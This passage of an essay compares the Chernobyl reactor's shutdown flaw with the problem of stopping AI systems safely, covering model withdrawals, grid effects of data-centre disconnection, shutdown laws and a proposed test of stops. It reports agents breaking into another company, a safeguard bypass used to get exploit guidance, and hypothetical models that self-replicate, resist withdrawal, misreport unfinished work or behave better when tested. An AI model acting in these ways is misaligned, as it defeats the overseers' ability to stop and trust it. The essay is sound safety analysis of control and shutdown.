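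Keeping GPT-4o also had risks. OpenAI had reversed an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and families have since sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to suicides. The people most at risk from such a model may also be the ones a sudden removal would hurt most. If so, withdrawing it could raise the danger to them before reducing it, though nobody has shown that this happened. That possibility is a reason to give notice and offer support.

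### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

The US government caused a much more sudden withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees.

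The order, which restricted who could use the models, took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide. Because the order covered foreign employees, it may also have kept some of the company's own engineers from working on the fault.

That fault was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, replied that several weaker models, all still on sale, could do the same. If this was true, the withdrawal removed little danger, since anyone who wanted this help could get it from those models.

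The harm from the order is also uncertain. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse it. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The complaint is plausible, especially for Mythos 5, which only defenders were supposed to have. Attackers could keep using other tools while defenders went back to slower ways of finding flaws. But the letter contains no count of missed vulnerabilities or successful attacks, and nobody appears to have published measurements of the effects on security teams, public services or ordinary users.

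Even with such measurements, this withdrawal would be a poor guide to more serious ones. The models had been available for only three days, so no one had lost the ability to work without them, and Anthropic's other models kept running. A hospital or bank that had used one model for years and had no second supplier would find a withdrawal much harder to cope with.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and the system then passed these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback for single requests would have been a gentler first response on 12 June if Anthropic had already built the filter.

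Customers may also choose a substitute that is harder to control, such as an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run these models, and no developer can withdraw the copies that customers run on their own machines. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that companies began moving to cheaper open-weight models while Fable 5 was offline. It did not show that the withdrawal caused the move, and low prices could explain it.

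Businesses still have little basis for planning. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the government imposed and lifted the controls without consulting the companies that depended on the models. It also kept the right to reimpose them without giving criteria for doing so. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, that the government has great power over such models but no coherent rules for using it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which ones it covered. A company can prepare for a withdrawal without knowing what might cause it, but it cannot judge how likely one is or how much notice to expect.

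### What happens to a grid when a data centre disconnects

Cutting the electricity to a data centre affects a different group, the people who share its power grid. The RBMK's designers worried about a grid suddenly losing a power station and having too little power, but a grid that suddenly loses a large consumer has too much.

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as people use from moment to moment. If demand drops suddenly, the generators keep receiving the same mechanical power from their turbines, so they speed up, and the frequency of the current rises with them. Before any control system reacts, the frequency changes at a rate of

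df/dt = f₀ ΔP / (2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America, ΔP is the surplus power and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H is the inertia constant, which is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity. If a grid with 60,000 megawatts of generators and an H of 5 seconds loses 3,000 megawatts of demand, its frequency starts to rise by 0.3 hertz a second. On a grid ten times as large, the same loss makes the frequency rise a tenth as fast.

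Voltage also rises, mostly near the lost demand. Power flowing through a line lowers the voltage at the far end, so operators raise it with equipment such as capacitor banks. When the flow drops, that equipment is still raising the voltage.

Both effects appeared in Virginia on 10 July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A component failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic equipment at each end tried three times to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Many of the data centres had controls that count dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute, staying there until someone switches them back by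 hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to bring it down. Neither rise did serious harm. NERC warned that reconnecting the load could cause more trouble in future, because if a large load returns all at once, operators must supply the extra power just as quickly.

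A much larger loss occurred in the same area on 22 July 2026. PJM, the region's grid operator, reported that a line failure led data centres using 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. Net demand across the PJM grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the standards allow, and the grid again escaped serious harm. The second disconnection is more worrying than the first because it means that a loss of demand can cause further losses.

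Data centres readily switch to batteries because doing so costs their owners almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive, according to POWER Magazine. Companies have also reused the same designs across sites, so many data centres respond to a disturbance in the same way at the same moment. NERC counted two such simultaneous drops in demand of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025.

The Texas grid can safely withstand a smaller sudden loss of demand than the grid Virginia belongs to, because it is much smaller and largely separate from its neighbours. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) put the limit at 3,200 megawatts. Developers have asked to connect more than 410,000 megawatts of large loads by 2030. Many of those projects may never be built, but a small fraction of them disconnecting together would exceed the limit.

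### Cutting the power without stopping the AI

In these incidents the data centres stopped drawing power from the grid but stayed powered, because batteries took over at once and generators could follow. Cutting the grid supply to a dangerous AI system could therefore disturb the grid and leave the AI running. Stopping the computing requires shutting down the servers, or disabling the backup power as well as the grid supply.

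Power stations can reduce their output in step with demand if operators warn the grid and shut down the servers gradually, but not if operators cut the grid connection first. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the losses of load it has observed happen within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond.

Texas has already legislated for disconnecting data centres, though to protect the grid from a shortage and not to stop AI. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reported that people call the power a "kill switch". The text of the 2025 law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, contains three separate arrangements:

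| Arrangement | Who it covers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cuts when the grid is short of power | Large users connected after 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas sites | Utilities install any equipment they need beforehand and coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible |
| Orders to use backup power | Large users whose own generators can meet at least half their demand | The user switches to its generators or reduces demand, once the grid operator has used nearly all its other options |
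| Paid reductions | Users of at least 75 megawatts that volunteer | The user gets at least 24 hours' notice and stays off until the emergency ends or it can return safely |

Only the compulsory cuts resemble a kill switch, because the backup-power orders let the data centre keep computing and so would not stop an AI system. During a power shortage, the grid's frequency is falling, and disconnecting a data centre helps by reducing demand, which brings the frequency back up. On a balanced grid, disconnecting it pushes the frequency too high. An AI emergency could come at either time, so whoever gives the order would need to know the state of the grid first.

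Rules for unplanned disconnections are developing slowly. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) set out seven actions for utilities and grid operators, after NERC found that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. The actions, which are not mandatory, include finding out how fast each data centre can reduce its demand and setting up direct communication with it. Both would also help in a deliberate shutdown.

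Binding standards should follow, and the first would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC submitted its proposal to the federal energy regulator in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM expects the requirement to stay connected through minor disturbances to come only in 2027. Texas has approved its own version, which carries no immediate penalties, according to Utility Dive.

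### Extreme options for stopping a rogue AI

If an AI system had copied itself to machines around the world, shutting down one company's data centres would not be enough. The American research institute RAND considered this situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). It examined three responses:

- **Electromagnetic pulses:** nuclear explosions high above the Earth would damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.
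- **A global internet shutdown:** governments and network operators would cut the connections that the AI uses to spread and coordinate.
- **Specialised software or AI:** defenders would release programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

RAND doubted that an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown or programs that hunt down the AI would work reliably. Each could also do enormous damage. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also disable hospitals and water pumps, and repairing a grid could take months. Cutting the internet would stop payments and deliveries, and cut off the people trying to coordinate the response from one another. Hunter programs would do less damage at first, but they might spread out of control themselves.

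The harm from a pulse or an internet shutdown would be immediate and nearly certain, while the benefit would depend on finding and disabling every important copy of the AI. If such a measure causes harm D and has a probability p of preventing harm H, it is worthwhile only when pH is greater than D. If the chance of success is one in five, the harm prevented must be more than five times the harm caused. It must be greater still if a failed attempt would leave people without the communications and electricity they need to try something else. These options make sense only against an AI that threatens something close to human extinction, which is a strong reason to stop a system before it spreads.

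### California's clause on critical infrastructure

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, addressed the collateral damage of an ordinary shutdown. It required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. While building that capability, developers also had to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

The clause only required developers to consider who depended on the model, and the words "as appropriate" let them decide how thoroughly. It did not forbid a disruptive shutdown or require a slower one. A developer often doesn't know what its customers use a model for, so the clause would have worked best if customers had also been required to report critical uses. Still, it addressed the danger that a shutdown can pose to people not involved in the emergency.

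Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The narrower law that California passed the next year, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement for the clause to modify. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would bring back the requirement, but would at least give officials the less disruptive options of slowing or suspending a model. Texas's law on large electricity users has the nearest working equivalent of the California clause, because it exempts certain critical sites and calls for utilities to coordinate cuts with their customers.

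### Staged withdrawal and rehearsed fallbacks

A developer can make a withdrawal less disruptive by doing it in stages. It might first stop accepting new customers, then block the most dangerous uses, and cut off hospitals and emergency services last. Some software companies also switch off an old service for a few minutes at a time before they retire it, so that customers who had forgotten they depended on it find out while it is still available.

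A dangerous model remains in use while it is withdrawn in stages. Suppose that withdrawing it at once causes 70 units of harm through disruption, while withdrawing it evenly over ten days causes only 10. If the danger falls in proportion to the number of users, the model does as much harm over those ten days as in five days of full use. Staging avoids 60 units of disruption, so it is better when the model does less than 12 units of harm a day at full use.

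If the danger comes from the model itself, removing users may not reduce it. A model that is trying to copy itself might need only one remaining connection. The danger would then continue at its full rate for all ten days, and staging would be better only if that rate were below 6 units a day. A growing danger would be worse, since one that began at one unit a day and doubled daily would total 1,023 units over the ten days. A model that can plan could also use the notice to act against its withdrawal.

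Rehearsing the fallback makes a sudden withdrawal less harmful, which matters most when there is no time to withdraw the service in stages. A hospital could switch off its AI sorting for one shift, with extra staff on hand, and time how long staff take to start keeping up with new results. It could repeat the exercise over three days, because tiredness and staff shortages may not show in one shift. Someone on every shift needs authority to start the fallback without asking the supplier. When the AI is back on, staff can keep sorting by hand for a while and compare their decisions with its suggestions before relying on it again.

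In the example above, if rehearsals cut the harm of a sudden withdrawal from 70 units to 20, staging the withdrawal would prevent only 10 units of harm. If the danger shrinks as the number of users falls, the threshold above which the developer should withdraw the model at once would then drop from 12 units of harm a day to 2.

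## Where the comparison with the reactor holds and where it fails

People can understand the problem with a half-finished bank transfer, a car that moves off after a collision or a hospital whose staff are out of practice without knowing about reactors. The comparison with Chernobyl is useful only if it helps people find similar problems they have not yet noticed. Whether it does depends on which features of the accident AI systems share.

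### Earlier comparisons between Chernobyl and AI

Writers on AI who mention Chernobyl usually seem to mean the accident in general rather than the control rods. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would get world leaders to act on AI safety. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, is about obedience and careers. It imagines a guard who could have removed Dyatlov from the control room, and compares AI research to the stage when engineers were designing the RBMK. A reader objected that there had been no quarrel in the control room, and that the accident would probably have happened within months even without Dyatlov.

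*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) uses Chernobyl to show that safety devices added to an inherently unsafe design can fail in exceptional circumstances. It concludes that developers should build human values into a model's training from the start. Its description of failure is close to what happened with Chernobyl's control rods, but the rods also sped up the reaction before failing to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by contrast, uses control rods as an example of the protection that advanced AI may need. That is fair for most reactors, whose rods absorb neutrons as soon as they enter the core.

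In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that four "curses" made the reactor hard to control: fast reactions, a narrow margin between useful power and an explosion, self-amplification, and complications. Their example of a complication is the rod effect, since no engineer had planned for a state in which lowering the rods would destroy the reactor. They think the unknown complications inside a large language model are far worse.

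They call their account drastically oversimplified, and some details conflict with the Soviet commission's findings. They place the xenon at the top of the core and the strongest reaction at the bottom, but the commission found the most xenon in the middle and the larger peak at the top. They also say reactivity was rising alarmingly before the operators pressed the button, but there is little support for this in the records. These errors don't invalidate the point about complications, but the second one affects what we can learn from the accident about when to stop.

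### The argument for testing AI interrupts

The case for treating the RBMK as a precedent can be put in five steps:

1. In some states, shutting a system down raises the hazard before lowering it.
2. Emergencies make those states more likely.
3. Tests in normal states miss them.
4. AI interrupts share the features that produced the effect in the RBMK.
5. People should therefore test AI interrupts in abnormal states before relying on them.

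A shutdown can raise the hazard in real use. An ordinary cut in power could bring the RBMK into a dangerous state within about an hour, and the operating rules then called for a shutdown. The Cruise collision happened on a city street to a car that was following its normal procedure. These cases are reason not to dismiss the problem as trivial on the grounds that almost any action does harm in some imaginable state, but they don't show how often it will occur with AI.

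A better objection to the link with emergencies is that, if Dyatlov was right, the operator at Chernobyl pressed AZ-5 calmly at the end of the work, and the shutdown itself created the emergency. But the link requires only that the same conditions make a shutdown both more likely and more dangerous, whether or not an emergency comes first. In the RBMK, xenon build-up did this by leading operators to withdraw rods, which lowered the ORM towards the level at which they had to shut the reactor down.

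Even a moderate link between dangerous states and stops matters. In an invented example, a system spends 1 per cent of its time in states where stopping is dangerous, and an hour in such a state is 50 times as likely to lead to a stop as a normal hour. About a third of all stops would then happen in dangerous states. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures for AI. IT Brief, a technology news site, describes one small incident that fits the pattern. An OpenAI model found many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to end. The command timed out, so it did no damage.

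The RBMK's history only partly supports the claim that tests miss dangerous states. Tests in 1983 showed that the rods could add reactivity, but nobody went on to establish what a full scram would do at low power with heavy xenon. Tests in normal states can miss the danger, and finding it achieves little unless someone has to act on the result.

*A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (2022) describes a milder example at an American reactor. After each refuelling, and before the reactor returns to full power, staff check that the control rods insert fully. In December 1995, a transformer fault shut down the first unit of the South Texas Project from full power, and three of its 57 rods stopped less than 8 centimetres short of full insertion. All three were in fuel of a new design. The earlier check had apparently not revealed this small shortfall.

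AI developers have had similar trouble with tests of a model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is a reason to expect surprises when stopping a model too, although stopping the model did not cause the failures OpenAI reported.

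The argument is weakest in claiming that AI interrupts share the RBMK's features, since a program has no graphite, void coefficient or core. The resemblance is in how the parts are arranged, which means that a shutdown command does not affect them all in the same way. A scram affected the top and bottom of the core differently, and cancelling an agent stops its next instruction but not the payment it has just sent. In both cases, the result depends on conditions that the operator may not be able to see.

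Both kinds of system can also use the same equipment for ordinary work and for stopping safely. The IAEA's experts noted that the RBMK's rods had to control power, distribute it evenly, limit the void coefficient and shut the reactor down, and that these jobs could conflict. An agent's credentials create a similar conflict because they let it both start payments and repair half-finished ones. Revoking them to stop the agent removes one means of repair.

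AI has no close counterpart to the steam that amplified the surge at Chernobyl. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for early harm from stopping an AI system, but a much weaker reason to expect a catastrophe.

People can install an untested stop, and use it if they must, without relying on it, so a dangerous system need not go without a stop while engineers test one. Relying on it would mean giving an agent more access, or deploying a model in more hospitals, on the assumption that stopping it will be safe. Testing would also take resources, but developers already devote substantial resources to detection. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

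### Where the reactor is a poor guide

Engineers fixed the RBMK's shutdown defect. Inserting neutron absorbers does not require reactivity to rise first. The precedent is a reason to inspect each shutdown mechanism for its own faults, but one bad design does not make all shutdowns suspect.

Another difference is that software can halt a process in a fraction of a second, while the RBMK's rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. A program that has stopped computing goes through no stage like the first few seconds of an RBMK scram. But its payments, access tokens and machinery may take much longer to reach a safe state, and people are slower still. OpenAI's staff have half an hour to dismiss an alarm, which is 100 times as long as the rods took.

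Stopping a program also has no built-in positive feedback like the kind steam caused in the RBMK. Forty half-done payments do not create more half-done payments, so the harm is roughly proportional to the amount of unfinished work.

Feedback can still arise in the systems around a program. When data centres in Virginia disconnected in July 2026, each megawatt of lost demand led to the loss of another 0.37 megawatts. This ratio works like *k* in a chain reaction. If every loss caused a further loss 0.37 times its size, the total would be about 1.6 times the first loss. At a ratio of 0.9, the total would be ten times the first loss, and at 1 or above, the losses would continue until something else stopped them.

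Engineers can test software much more easily than a reactor. They can save a copy of an agent and its surroundings, stop the agent, restore both and repeat the test thousands of times. Stopped computation can often resume too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August 2026 after pausing it to strengthen safety and security. However, restoring a program does not undo effects in the outside world, such as a customer's missing payment.

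Other differences make AI harder to stop safely. Unlike a reactor core, a model may anticipate being stopped and act on that expectation. Making the model welcome a stop would not fully solve this, as Conitzer (2026) explains in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Conitzer proposes giving an AI the main goal of being switched off, with useful work as a secondary goal. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (closed software environments), with an off switch between the inner and outer walls. If it became capable enough to break through the inner wall, it would reach the switch and turn itself off.

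Conitzer warns that an AI that wanted to shut down might first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or delay while it changed the world to make its shutdown more certain. Either would create a hazard, at best a temporary one. The AI would therefore have to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, which is difficult to specify precisely.

A reactor also has its core in one place, while copies of a model may run elsewhere. Stopping one copy could disrupt the people who depend on it without removing the original danger. The stop would then be worse than one that briefly raises the hazard, because no reduction in danger would follow the added harm.

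Finally, physicists have equations that predict how a reactor will respond. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' book, describes how Enrico Fermi predicted which movement of a control rod would make the reaction keep growing in the first reactor experiment, in 1942. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut it down. The supplement argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

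The RBMK's designers had equations for the reactor's behavior, yet for years they underestimated the effect of losing its coolant. Chan and Dastur used such equations to find a simple rule for which power profiles made a scram add reactivity. Engineers have no comparable rule for which states make stopping an AI agent dangerous. Tests of AI interrupts therefore have to cover more states, and passing in one state is weaker evidence about the others.

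### The ability to stop as a margin that operation can use up

The closest parallel is in the Chernobyl operators' decisions rather than the reactor's physics. They kept the reactor running by withdrawing control rods, and each withdrawal made it harder to shut down safely, though the reactor could still look steady. By the time they needed to shut it down, the withdrawals had made doing so dangerous.

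AI systems can lose the ability to stop safely in a similar way. A company might let an agent handle more payments at once, give it longer-lasting access, or stop training staff to do its work. Each change may be useful and cause no trouble while the agent is running. Successful stops can also lead to this loss. Conitzer worries that if an AI kept switching itself off, its developers would keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get some work out of it, until the safeguard no longer served its purpose.

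This margin can be defined using the excess harm, E(T), that a stop would cause if it began now:

M = L − max E(T)

Here max E(T) is the highest level the excess would reach, and L is the highest level people will accept. If M is negative, stopping would do more early harm than they will accept.

In the bank example, suppose the measure of harm is the money left between accounts, and the bank will accept up to €50,000. At 20 transfers a second, a stop leaves €20,000 between accounts, so the margin is €30,000. Staff then triple the agent's speed to clear a queue. A stop would now leave 120 payments half done, worth €60,000, and the margin would be −€10,000. Every payment still arrives within two seconds, so customers notice nothing unless someone stops the agent.

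Real systems would need several measures. The ones below are proposals, and nobody has shown that they predict harm.

| Proposed measure | What would reduce the margin | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight actions that nobody can reverse, by number and value | Running more of them at once | Start no more until some finish |
| Tasks without a fallback that is ready in time | Giving the system new tasks, or losing trained staff | Add no new users or tasks |
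| Time to the next safe stopping point | Longer steps | Divide the work into shorter steps |
| How long access would last after a stop | Longer-lived tokens | Issue shorter ones |
| Time since staff last rehearsed the fallback | Postponing rehearsals | Hold one before expanding use |

The ORM's history offers a warning about such measures, because a dangerous arrangement of rods could have the same ORM as a safe one. This led the IAEA's experts to question the whole concept. Likewise, a bank should not look only at the average of one irreversible €1 million payment and a thousand small refunds.

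Unlike the reactor's operational reactivity margin (ORM), a measure of an AI agent's unfinished work should be visible immediately and should limit the agent automatically. The figures should come from the bank or other outside services, because a faulty agent may misreport what it has left unfinished.

Most importantly, a low margin should not by itself require an abrupt stop, although the RBMK's rules required one. A better rule would apply well before the margin reaches zero and would first restore it, for example by blocking new debits until the missing credits arrive. If the agent is sending money to thieves, though, completing those credits would be the wrong way to restore the margin.

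### Whether the precedent is a reason to hesitate

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Chernobyl that people should shut down a poorly understood, dangerous device as soon as its behaviour looks strange. A shutdown probably triggered the accident, so their reasoning makes more sense if the shutdown comes early enough. A scram on the morning before the accident, when the rules already required a shutdown, would probably have worked, although weakly.

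Operators who waited for strange behaviour before shutting the reactor down might still have been too late. The Soviet commission estimated that no emergency shutdown could have worked safely from a point only about two minutes after the unexplained fall in power on the night of the accident. A measure of the shutdown margin would have been a better guide than the reactor's behaviour, provided the operators had understood it.

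OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out a rule for a similar decision. If the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after the system detects something concerning, so an hour could pass before a pause.

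The rule allows some hesitation but puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Whether half an hour is too long depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose that a real problem does 1 unit of harm a minute and that pausing for a false alarm does 10 units. If one alarm in ten is real, waiting half an hour does 3 units of harm on average, which is worthwhile only if the teams have more than a one-in-three chance of recognising a false alarm in that time. If half the alarms are real, waiting does 15 units of harm on average and can prevent at most 5.

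Transient hazard would be another drawback of pausing, but it is probably small in the cases OpenAI has in mind. The rule applies largely to training and evaluation, where no hospital or bank depends on the model's answers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It reported great cost and delay to its research, but no damage from the pause itself.

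False alarms better explain the half hour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that the automatic monitor on its public service, which can stop a conversation, may flag legitimate activity. Teams that are constantly interrupted may start to ignore the alarms or press for weaker controls.

Instead of ordering a full stop or doing nothing for 30 minutes, responders could immediately block new irreversible actions, let safe actions finish and use the time to investigate. This would be a poor choice if an agent were attacking another company, because every further step might do damage. An immediate stop would then be better, even if it left some work half done.

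The Chernobyl precedent is a reason to prepare different ways to stop an AI system and to use them early. It justifies hesitation only when there is specific evidence that stopping could do harm comparable to the danger itself. Such evidence existed for the RBMK, but the operators had never received it.

Preparation matters more as people leave the shutdown decision to machines. Axios reported that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could save the half hour, but nobody would be there to notice that the system was in an unusual state. An automatic scram might well have destroyed the Chernobyl reactor too.

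### A test of stops in abnormal states

A useful test would compare stopping an AI system with leaving it running, starting from the same state each time. It could work as follows:

1. Engineers list conditions that might make a stop dangerous, such as heavy load, many in-flight actions, a failed network connection, an absent fallback team, expiring credentials or advance warning to the agent.
2. They put the system into different combinations of these conditions and save each state.
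3. From each saved state they start two copies, stop one and let the other continue.
4. They record the harm in both at short intervals. The difference, averaged over many pairs, gives an estimate of E(T).
5. They restart the stopped copy and check for repeated or missing actions.

The engineers should decide beforehand how much early harm is acceptable and apply that limit to each state separately. If a stop caused no early harm in 63 of 64 states and 64 units in the other, the average across states would be only 1 unit. They should also record the worst single result in each state, because averaging the results within a state can hide a rare disaster.

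An AI system's shutdown mechanism could be tested on a scale that was impossible with a reactor. Six conditions that are each either present or absent give 64 combinations. If 1 per cent of stops from a given state cause a serious failure, 300 trials have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. Testing every combination 300 times would take 19,200 pairs of runs, which 100 machines could finish in 32 hours if each run lasted five minutes.

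Each added condition doubles the number of combinations, so engineers would soon have to choose which to test. The conditions that might prompt someone to press the button should come first. If the stop is meant for a cyberattack, the test should include one, with some systems already damaged and staff busy elsewhere. Testing after long runs also matters, because a newly started agent has had little time to build up unfinished work or obscure dependencies.

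The results would depend on how closely the simulated banks, websites and customers resembled real ones. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than it would in a real stop. Staff cannot be copied, so the fallback needs low-stakes live rehearsals. A simulation can show what happens to the backlog if people take three hours to reach full speed, but a rehearsal is needed to measure how long they actually take.

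Before the tests begin, the organisation should also name someone with the authority to limit the system's use after a bad result, until engineers have fixed the fault and repeated the test.
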